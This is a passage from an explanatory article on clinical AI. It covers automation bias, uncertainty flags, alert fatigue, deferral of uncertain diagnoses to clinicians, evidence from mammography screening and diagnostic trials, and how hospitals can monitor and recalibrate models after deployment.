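Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can affect physicians even when they know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, compared physicians who received flawed AI advice with others who received error-free AI advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports figures that appear to come from this trial. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI advice, the difference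 shows the effect of flawed advice compared with error-free advice, not whether physicians would have done better without AI.

Experience with patients may not correct a false belief about the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. Participants read on screen that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

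The classification was wrong in both experiments. In the first (105 participants), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second (118 participants), 70% recovered with or without the drug. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
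| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The label changed which patients the physicians treated. In the first experiment, they left on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to learn how such patients fared without the drug. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

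The experiments do not show that AI labels are more misleading than other labels, because no group received the same labels from a human expert and no group worked without labels. People can also come to believe in a useless treatment without any AI, especially when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether the system had been validated, and they acknowledge that a real clinician would have much more information about each patient. They did not test an uncertainty flag, but their results suggest that clinicians may not notice a wrong classification even when they see outcomes.

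### Less scrutiny for cases without a flag

A flag on some cases may suggest that the others are safe. If reviewers then check the unflagged cases less carefully, the flag can increase the total number of missed errors. Let $s$ be the share of the model's errors that receive a flag, $d_f$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $d_u$ the share of unflagged errors that they catch. The share of all errors caught is

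$$s\,d_f + (1-s)\,d_u.$$

Suppose clinicians catch 50% of the model's errors when they check every report without flags. The hospital then introduces a flag that marks 40% of the errors, and clinicians catch 80% of those, which is 32% of the total. To match their earlier performance, they must also catch 30% of the unflagged errors. If they catch only 10% of them, the total falls to 38%, even though the flag works as designed.

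The income experiment suggests this can happen, because a high confidence score made people much more likely to follow a wrong prediction. Nobody has measured how much it happens with clinical flags in routine use. A hospital can find out by including some unflagged cases with known errors and comparing how many of these errors clinicians catch before and after it introduces the system. The label on unflagged cases may also matter, since "no warning" is more accurate than a green tick, which looks like approval.

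### Alert fatigue

Too many flags can cause alert fatigue, where people stop responding to warnings because so many are false or unimportant. A common measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss.

Override rates need careful interpretation because some alerts are false. In the pharmacist trial, if each piece of advice to reject a bottle counts as an alert, every pharmacist received 22 correct alerts and 16 false ones.

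| Alerts that pharmacists overrode | AI advice | AI advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| False alerts | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All alerts | 39% | 39% |

Pharmacists with the histogram made better decisions about both correct and false alerts, but the overall override rate was the same in both groups. A hospital that tracked only that rate would have missed the difference. Overriding a false alert is the right decision, so hospitals should track the share of correct alerts that staff dismiss.

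These rates come from sessions of about an hour, so they cannot show how pharmacists would respond after months of alerts. The mix of alerts was also unusual, because the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% to include enough mistakes. Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when few bottles are filled incorrectly. If one bottle in 1,000 has the wrong pills and the AI wrongly rejects 1.5% of the others, about 15 of every 16 alerts are false, which gives staff good reason to expect the next one to be false.

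Uncertainty flags have the same weakness. In the CLIN-LLM test, a physician who dismissed every flag would have been right at least 88% of the time, because few of the flagged diagnoses were wrong. That habit could form quickly and would be hard to reverse. A stricter threshold would produce fewer flags. Software could also interrupt physicians only for possible errors that would cause serious harm and list the rest for later review.

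### The "humble AI" proposal

*AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a "humble AI" framework, proposed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that pairs a warning with a suggested next step. Developers can add the framework's modules to existing clinical models. One module calculates an Epistemic Virtue Score to check whether the model's confidence matches the available evidence. If confidence is too high, the system pauses, flags the mismatch, and requests a particular test or recommends a specialist. Leo Anthony Celi, the senior author, compares this to a co-pilot who tells a physician when to seek a second opinion.

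A flag that requests a specific action could be more useful to a physician than a general warning. For a patient with chest pain, it could read "repeat the troponin test in three hours" instead of "low confidence". But this requires a score that can detect missing evidence, and Hossain and colleagues' system mostly failed to do so when they deleted key facts from exam questions.

In March 2026 the team was building the framework into systems based on the MIMIC records and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Shryock reports these plans but no results on diagnostic accuracy, workload or patients' health. Researchers could first remove a decisive finding from real records and measure how often the system prompts for it. They could then run a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without these prompts, and count corrected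 errors, unnecessary tests and treatment delays.

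## Whether deferral prevents diagnostic errors

Deferral can prevent a diagnostic error only if the clinician who receives the case diagnoses it correctly. Clinicians also replace some of the model's right answers with wrong ones, which reduces the benefit.

### Errors flagged and errors prevented

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong. The system flags 200 cases for clinician review, including 50 of the errors. Clinicians correct 80% of those 50, which removes 40 errors, but they also give a wrong answer on 10% of the 150 flagged cases that the model had right, which adds 15. The total falls from 100 errors to 75. Abstention recall is 50% because the system flagged half the errors, but review reduced total errors by only 25%. Reading recall as the share of errors prevented therefore overestimates the benefit by a factor of two.

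If the system defers $E$ wrong answers and $R$ right ones, and clinicians correct a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoil a share $s$ of the right ones, then

$$\text{errors prevented} = cE - sR.$$

Deferral prevents more errors than it causes only if the share of deferred answers that are wrong is above $s/(c+s)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers that clinicians correct and $s$ is the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones. In the example, this threshold is 0.1/0.9, or 11%, and 25% of the deferred answers are wrong. If the system had deferred 200 cases at random, only 20 of its answers would have been wrong. Clinicians would have corrected 16 of these and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, leaving two more errors than the model made alone.

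The benefit also depends on what the hospital would do without deferral. Suppose that clinicians working alone would also make 25 errors on the 200 flagged cases. On the other 800, they would avoid 40 of the model's 50 errors, leaving 10, but would misdiagnose 2% of the 750 cases the model got right, adding 15, for another 25 errors. Suppose also that clinicians who see the model's answer on every case would correct 70 of its errors and change 10 of its right answers to wrong ones.

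| Arrangement | Cases a clinician reads | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 100 |
| Model with deferral | 200 | 75 |
| Clinician alone | 1,000 | 50 |
| Clinician who sees every answer | 1,000 | 40 |

A hospital that switched from clinicians alone to this system would save 800 readings but have 25 more errors. A study that compared deferral only with the model alone would report 25 fewer errors. That comparison is relevant if the hospital would otherwise let the model decide by itself. For most diagnoses the alternative is a clinician, so a study also needs to compare deferral with clinicians alone. It should include a third comparison, with clinicians who see the model's answer for every case, because ordinary decision support may prevent more errors than deferral does.

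### Simulations that assume a perfect reviewer

Many studies of deferral, including one by Vazhentsev and colleagues on hospital records, remove the flagged cases and report the model's accuracy on the rest. Treating that figure as the accuracy of the whole system assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. In the 1,000-case example, this assumption would double the number of errors prevented from 25 to 50. The 41% claim in the first MedBayes-Lite paper lacked even this kind of simulation.

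Loftus and colleagues' review includes a study that used nearly 90,000 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease. The system's sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it detected, was above 85% when it referred the 20% of decisions with the highest uncertainty. This result does not show whether an eye specialist would have correctly diagnosed the referred photographs.

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that deferring difficult findings cuts classification errors by up to a third. The study, published in *Scientific Reports*, appears to be the final version of a preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025), which used the same network, datasets and entropy rule. The network is convolutional, not a transformer. It gives a probability for each disease and withholds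 its answer on any disease whose entropy is above a threshold. In the preprint, this rule gave a higher average AUROC than one based on confidence intervals.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of healthy cases the model correctly identifies. Yesil reports that when the model answered 70% of the questions, balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for the four diseases tested, and balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. A summary of a revised manuscript, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), gives a wider range of gains, 0.04 to 0.09, on 11,212 test images. The improvement also appeared on two other datasets and when the researchers tested the model on a dataset excluded from its training.

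These results are good evidence that entropy can pick out difficult findings, because random deferral would not improve accuracy on the rest. However, they describe only the answers the model kept. If the ordinary error rate among those answers also fell by 30%, the 70% of answers it kept would contain 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of its errors. Radiologists would receive the other 51%, but the study did not measure how many they would correct.

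As with individual diagnosis codes, the share of cases that need review is higher than the deferral rate for each finding. If the model defers each of the four diseases on 30% of images, independently of the others, 76% of images have at least one deferred finding. The true share is probably lower, because a blurred image makes several findings uncertain at once, but a radiologist may still have to open far more than 30% of the images.

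### Recorded decisions by radiologists

A stronger design uses clinicians' recorded decisions. Researchers take old cases with known outcomes, let the model answer the ones it is confident about, and use the clinician's decision for the rest. The clinician's mistakes on these difficult cases then count as errors by the system.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to German mammograms. Its convolutional network gives each exam a score from 0 to 1. The system labels exams below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. The main external test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that supplied no training data. The researchers weighted the results to match the much lower share of cancers in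 real screening.

The table shows results for three pairs of thresholds. The last column is the share of exams that the system correctly classified as normal without a radiologist.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly handled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
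| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but at the main setting the combination was better than either alone, which is the aim of deferral. Among 10,000 women with 60 cancers, the combination at this setting would find one or two more cancers than a single radiologist and raise about 100 fewer false alarms.

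The study compared the system with one radiologist, whereas the German programme uses two and then a consensus meeting. This process had found every cancer in the data. The study therefore could not count cancers that both readers missed, and when the system "rescued" a cancer that one reader had missed, the other reader had already caught it. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the model. Vara, which develops the system, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

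*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The system leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns when to rely on it and when to defer to a clinician. It learns this from cases that record the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. The study included some cancers that screening had missed. If radiologists were right more often than the model among past cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, CoDoC would defer new cases in that range to a radiologist. The developer can give more weight to missed cancers or to false alarms.

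When the data include few cancers, many thresholds can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates over neighbouring scores to avoid choosing among these thresholds arbitrarily. A direct search for the best thresholds, as Leibig and colleagues used, gave almost the same results as CoDoC on large datasets, but CoDoC did better with fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of screening. Sensitivity is lower than in the German study partly because some of these cancers may not have been visible when the women were screened.

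| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

At the last setting, the system found as many cancers as double reading, with about a fifth fewer false alarms and 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The setting that found more cancers also raised more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as non-inferior, but their margin allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. The actual drop was one point, which means about 20 more false alarms and roughly one more cancer found per 2,000 women.

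Some of the other results rest on few patients. In one American dataset, CoDoC and radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, which corresponds to 29 of 30 cancers. CoDoC raised specificity there from 84.5% to 90.9% with less than half the readings, and that improvement is more certain because specificity was measured on thousands of women without cancer.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested deferral with five commercial tuberculosis systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Deferring some cases to radiologists improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three systems, but did not significantly improve it for the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule would help, they let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer and fitted it directly on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, there was almost no gain. A hospital could run the same check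 on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

Clinicians and models may also find the same cases hard. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Verboom and colleagues in which radiologists made more mistakes on mammograms that the AI was uncertain about. The hybrid approach still cut their workload by 38% without changing the recall or cancer detection rates. In the 1,000-case example, if clinicians corrected only 60% of the flagged errors and wrongly changed 20% of the flagged correct answers, they would remove 30 errors and add 30.

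Recorded decisions reflect the difficulty of deferred cases, but they come from radiologists who did not know that a model had selected the case. A radiologist who reads only deferred mammograms might examine each one more carefully, or might tire sooner without easy cases in between. Only a study of the system in use can measure these effects.

### Breast screening with AI in use

PRAIM studied a later version of the Vara system in use in Germany's breast screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software labelled the least suspicious exams "normal", and its "safety net" warned radiologists when they had judged an exam normal that the software rated highly suspicious. Radiologists could still read every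 exam, so the system did not make the final decision on any of them.

After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when it used AI and 5.7 when it did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It called women back for more tests at about the same rate, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These figures depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the exams labelled "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to account for the radiologists' choices, giving the most weight to exams that could easily have been in either group. Several alternative analyses gave similar results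 but, unlike a randomised trial, they cannot rule out every difference between the groups.

PRAIM also provides real counts that show the difference between flagging errors and preventing them. The table tracks the safety net's warnings among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

| Stage | Exams |
|---|---|
| The model found the exam highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had judged it normal, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
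| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| The clinic recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| The tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted only 48% of the warnings they saw, whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. Some of the 1,156 rejected warnings may have been correct, and only follow-up can show how many.

Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be too strong, because for 59% of the women in the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The other might have found some of these cancers without the warning. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some DCIS never becomes dangerous, so finding it can lead to unnecessary treatment. DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women.

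The "normal" label may have changed how carefully radiologists looked. They spent an average of 39 seconds on exams with the label and 67 seconds on the others. Less time is reasonable for easy exams, but it could mean less scrutiny of the model's mistakes. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams labelled "normal" in the AI group. A system that handled those exams without a radiologist would have missed all 20. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that such a system would still have found 16.7% more cancers than reading without AI and recalled 15% fewer women.

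Sweden's MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the comparison in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The AI group included 53,043 women and the standard group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Lund University explains that an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each exam, and that the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

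The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that appears between screening rounds after screening did not detect it. This is close to what patients would regard as a missed diagnosis, although some interval cancers start growing only afterward. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but not that AI prevented interval cancers, because a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance.

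Sensitivity improved more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. If sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, these percentages imply about 339 cancers found with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 77 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the others would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm, so the number of additional cancers found is a poor estimate of diagnostic errors prevented. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer large ones, which would matter for treatment if the difference is real.

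Neither study tested deferral by epistemic uncertainty. PRAIM treats very low and very high suspicion scores as confident, without measuring whether different versions of the model would give similar scores. MASAI assigns readers by risk, so an exam with a confident cancer prediction gets more human attention, whereas a rule that deferred only uncertain cases would give it less. Both systems examine standard images for one disease, and the programmes can check their results against biopsies and later screening. A language model that reads a discharge summary may have to choose among hundreds of diagnoses, often without a definitive test to check its answer. The results of MASAI and PRAIM are encouraging for dividing work between radiologists and software, but they provide little evidence about MC dropout in a clinical transformer.

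### Language models that advise physicians

ALLIANCE, a randomised trial reported in September 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for use in diagnosis. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) identifies the primary paper as a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. The trial gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Half the physicians could use Prof. Valmed, and the others used their normal sources of information. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatology specialists.

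MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports these results:

| Outcome | With Prof. Valmed | With usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis was right | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The difference in time was statistically significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. The trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement in the top-three result, and three difficult cases cannot represent ordinary practice. Still, the trial was meant to test whether the software improved the identification of rheumatic diseases, according to its registration (Philipps University Marburg, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*), and physicians' first choices did not improve compared with the control group's.

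Physicians' accuracy rose after they looked for help, from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with their usual sources, according to Yesil Science. Without a control group, the 11-percentage-point gain in the software group would have looked like an effect of the software.

Physicians also became more overconfident. With Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 to 24 points. Their first choice was right 33.3% of the time, the same rate as the software's. This fits the researchers' finding that many physicians relied too much on the software, though equal averages do not show that they gave the same answers.

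ALLIANCE compared physicians who saw the model's answers with physicians who did not. It did not test deferral, because physicians could consult the model on every case and the software did not choose which cases needed their attention. A deferral system would have to send difficult cases to someone who could solve them, and a general physician who is right a third of the time would leave most of the errors in place. The time saving could still let a clinic defer more cases, because a physician who takes 94 seconds per case could review 38 an hour instead of 17.

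AI Consult, a language-model tool that the clinic chain Penda Health uses in Kenya, checks the record after a clinician has seen the patient and entered a decision, and warns of possible mistakes. This resembles the safety net in PRAIM more than deferral. Because a clinician sees every patient, a study of AI Consult can show whether a second check catches clinicians' errors, but not whether a model can identify the cases it shouldn't handle alone.

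### Dropout uncertainty with clinicians

Loftus and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2022 and found that MC dropout was the most common way of measuring uncertainty, and that researchers had rarely used uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients. Most of the studies reported how well the estimates worked on stored images, which is an early step towards helping patients.

In the trial by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists saw uncertainty estimates from MC dropout, but they checked every bottle, so the trial tested the display of uncertainty rather than deferral. In the Aachen chest X-ray study, an AI agent, not a clinician, received the flags.

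None of these trials used dropout uncertainty from a clinical language model to decide which patients a clinician should assess, and then counted the diagnoses that changed for the better and for the worse. The claim that MC dropout prevents diagnostic errors therefore depends on combining separate studies, some showing that uncertainty can identify some of a model's errors and others showing that clinicians correct some errors when warned. Multiplying the two rates is unreliable, because the errors a model flags may also be the ones clinicians find hardest.

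A direct trial could randomly assign patients to usual care, to clinicians who see every model answer, or to deferral. Physicians who do not know a patient's group would judge whether the final diagnosis was right. To separate the effect of MC dropout from that of deferral itself, the trial would need a fourth group with the same number of cases sent for review, but selected by the corrected confidence of a single pass.

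The trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in diagnostic errors from 10% to 7.5% of patients, and more if each clinician treated many of them. It would need about 42,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a half-percentage-point improvement from using MC dropout instead of a single pass, from 7.5% to 7%.

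## Keeping the system calibrated after deployment

A temperature or intercept fitted at launch suits the hospital's patients, records and software at the time. Later, the hospital may open a stroke unit and take in sicker patients. A new note template may fill in "no chest pain" unless the physician deletes it. The supplier may replace the model with a version whose logits need a different temperature. Any of these changes can cause the model's confidence to drift away from its accuracy, with no visible sign on the screen. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, switching from Indian to American exam questions raised the uncorrected PubMedBERT's ECE from 0.255 to 0.325.

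### When only the disease rate changes

A change in how common a disease is can break calibration by itself. Take a clinic that sees 1,000 coughing children a month and uses a model to look for whooping cough. The model detects a pattern of findings that occurs in 80% of the children with the disease and 10% of those without it.

| | Normal month | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Children with whooping cough | 100 | 300 |
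| Children with the pattern | 170 | 310 |
| Share of them who have the disease | 47% | 77% |
| Children without the pattern | 830 | 690 |
| Share of them who have the disease | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The model assigns a risk of 47% to children with the pattern and 2.4% to the rest. These risks are correct in a normal month. It assigns the same risks during the outbreak because each child's findings look the same as before. It therefore predicts about 160 cases across both groups when there are 300. If the clinic sends children without the pattern home without a review, it misses 60 cases a month instead of 20.

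The model still ranks the children as well as before, so its AUROC would not reveal the problem. Refitting the intercept would correct both risks. The rise in the share of children with the pattern, from 17% to 31%, is an earlier warning because the clinic can see it before any laboratory results come back.

### Whether uncertainty rises for unfamiliar patients

Drift would be less dangerous if a model became uncertain whenever its patient population changed, because the system would then send more cases to clinicians. Researchers in Leipzig examined this in two studies of transformers that predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Both studies used a MIMIC-III benchmark of 21,139 patients and 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose. Each token represented one measurement and its time.

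Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, compared an ensemble of 33 transformers with a transformer that had two Bayesian layers, whose weights are distributions instead of fixed numbers. They discarded the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions and measured how well each model separated deaths from survivals among the rest. When they used mutual information, the measure of disagreement, to rank uncertainty, the AUROC rose by 0.056 for the ensemble and 0.037 for the Bayesian model.

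Most of this gain came from removing patients whose predicted risk was in the middle of the scale, where mutual information tends to be high, which left the clear-cut cases. To separate this effect from that of disagreement itself, the researchers grouped patients with similar predicted risks and ranked them by disagreement only within each group. The gains shrank to 0.014 and 0.002, so disagreement between models added almost no information about errors beyond the predicted risk.

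Lindenmeyer and colleagues suggest that networks tend to interpolate almost linearly between known cases, so their predictions are similar even where they have no data. They conclude that neither method can reliably identify patients unlike those in the training data. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the test patients came from the same hospital records as the training patients and may not have differed much from them.

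The group's next study, *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025), did include unfamiliar patients, which the researchers simulated by altering real records. One method replaced measurements with random noise. The other replaced them with other patients' measurements, so each value was realistic but the combination might not be. The share of altered measurements varied from patient to patient.

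The study compared an ensemble of eight transformers with a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP is designed to preserve the distances between patients as their data pass through the network, and it assigns more uncertainty to patients farther from the training cases. The researchers set each method's threshold to flag 30% of ordinary test patients, so flagging at random at the same rate would miss 70% of the altered ones.

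| Altered patients without a flag | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.6% | under 0.7% |
| Other patients' measurements | 33.7% | 22.3% |

Uncertainty rose on inputs unlike the training data, but much more reliably for nonsense values than for odd combinations of normal ones. The ensemble also missed a few patients whose records were more than half noise. SNGP had made no such mistakes on simple two-dimensional data. It may have done worse here partly because a transformer's attention layers do not preserve distances.

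The figures for swapped measurements may exaggerate the failure, since some of the missed patients had few measurements changed, and replacing a heart rate of 85 with one of 88 does little to make a patient unfamiliar. They could also understate it, because real unfamiliar patients may be harder to detect than artificial ones. Neither study tested MC dropout, but a hospital has no reason to assume that disagreement among dropout passes would be more useful than disagreement among separately trained models.

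These results also mean that the flag rate may not reveal a change in a unit's patients. If a tenth of them became unfamiliar in the same way as the swapped records, the ensemble's flag rate would rise only from 30% to about 34%. In a unit with 200 patients a month, chance alone often moves the rate by three percentage points.

### When a number is wrong

To test MedBayes-Lite, Hossain and colleagues altered 300 MedMCQA questions in six ways, including deleting key evidence. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1.

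| Alteration | Fall in average confidence | Rise in deferrals | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail added | 0.051 | 7.3 points | 37% |
| Contradictory symptom added | 0.033 | 6.0 points | 34% |
| Key evidence removed | 0.015 | 3.7 points | 19% |
| Laboratory value removed | 0.006 | 1.7 points | 16% |
| Number altered | −0.001 | 1.3 points | 14% |
| Wording made vague | 0.000 | 0.0 points | 16% |

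The system became more cautious when someone added a distracting or contradictory detail. When someone changed a number, it deferred only about four more questions, although about 42 answers changed. It may already have been deferring many of the questions whose answers changed, so the table does not show how many new errors would have reached a patient.

A model can be right to stay equally confident when a number changes. A potassium level of 6.8 indicates a different clinical situation from 3.8, but the right response may be just as clear. Steady confidence is dangerous when the number is wrong. If a nurse types 50 units of insulin instead of 5, every dropout pass receives 50, and the passes can agree completely on an answer based on the wrong dose. BERT-type models also split "0.5" into separate tokens for the digits and the decimal point, so a tenfold dose error can change the text very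 little.

Doses and laboratory values therefore need checks that do not depend on the model's confidence. Software can reject entries with impossible values or missing units, compare a result with the patient's previous one, and compare a dose with limits for the patient's weight and kidney function. The FDA guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of such rules. One flags low potassium or magnesium when a physician orders digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when either is low. Another warns against giving certain beta blockers to a patient with asthma.

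A range check cannot catch a potassium level of 4.0 that should have been 6.0, because 4.0 is normal. Copying values directly from the laboratory system prevents more of these errors than any check on typed text. To test the checks before launch, the hospital can change one number in each of a few hundred real records, some by a factor of ten and others by a small amount, and count how many changes the checks catch.

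### A monitoring routine

Some signs of drift appear within hours, while others depend on outcomes that take months.

| Measure | When it is available | Possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and flag rate | Same day | New patients, a new template, a software update |
| Reviewers' agreement with the model | Within days | A less accurate model, or less careful reviewers |
| Confidence compared with accuracy | Weeks to months | Drift in the confidence scale |

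Coverage and the flag rate need separate counts because a clinic may review every insulin dose, flagged or not, and staff may let flagged answers through unread on a busy day. A change in agreement is also ambiguous. If reviewers used to accept 70% of the model's answers on flagged cases and now accept 90%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely.

The hospital should calculate all of these measures for each site and patient group. Suppose the model's average confidence is 85% at two hospitals. It is right 90% of the time at the larger one, which has three quarters of the patients, and 70% of the time at the smaller one. Overall accuracy is 85%, so the combined figures look perfect even though the model is badly overconfident at the smaller hospital.

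A supplier may update the model without announcing it, so the hospital needs a different test to detect updates. It can store a few hundred old cases and run them through the system every week, with a fixed random seed if the system uses MC dropout. If the probabilities for these cases change, the software has changed, and staff should repeat the calibration check before relying on the old threshold.

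Successful use of a model can also look like drift. If a sepsis alarm leads physicians to give antibiotics earlier, fewer of the high-risk patients die and the predicted risks appear too high. Recalibrating to those outcomes would lower the predicted risks and might silence the alarm that prompted the earlier treatment. Monitoring staff therefore need to record treatment along with outcomes.

### Why reviewed cases give a biased picture

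Clinicians normally check only the flagged cases, which are the ones the model most often gets wrong. Suppose the system flags 200 of 1,000 cases and accepts the rest, and the model is wrong on 60 of the flagged cases and 40 of the accepted ones. The model is right 90% of the time and the flags catch 60% of its errors, but from the reviewed cases alone it would appear to be right only 70% of the time, with every error flagged. Clinicians also can't use the reviewed cases to check the model's confidence above the threshold, where an undetected error is most likely to reach a patient.

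Auditing a random sample of the accepted cases corrects this. If $N$ is the number of cases, $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that someone checks case $i$, then the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, clinicians check every flagged case, so each of the 60 errors they find counts once. An auditor who checks 100 of the 800 accepted cases would find about five errors, and each counts eight times. The estimated error rate is (60 + 40) / 1,000, or 10%, which is correct. The hospital can audit risky cases more often, such as half of all insulin doses, as long as it adjusts the weights to match and gives every accepted case some chance of selection.

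A single small audit gives an imprecise estimate. Five errors in 100 cases are compatible with anything from 13 to 90 errors among the 800. If ten such audits find 50 errors in total, the range narrows to between 30 and 52 per 800. The auditor should record an answer for each case before seeing the model's.

A similar bias arises when only some patients get a definitive test. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of a lung clot for a group of 100 patients. Physicians scan the 40 who look most unwell and find clots in 16. The rate among scanned patients is 40%, so the model seems to underestimate the risk by half, and recalibrating it on the scans would make its predictions too high for everyone else. Following a random sample of the 60 unscanned patients for three months to check for clots would show that their rate is much lower.

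### Triggers for recalibration

The hospital should decide before launch which results will lead to action, because staff used to the system may explain away a bad month. A new model version, prompt or note template should trigger an immediate calibration check, as should a flag rate that stays outside its usual range for a week. For audited cases, the trigger might be a gap of more than five percentage points between confidence and accuracy, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. An audit needs about 385 cases to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within three points, so small sites may have to combine several months of cases.

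Adding triggers increases the number of false alarms. Monthly checks of five patient groups at each of ten sites would produce two or three alarms a month at the 95% level, even if nothing had changed. At the 99.9% level there would be about one every 20 months, but real drift would take longer to detect. A hospital could use the 95% level to start an investigation and the 99.9% level to stop the model from answering without human review at that site.

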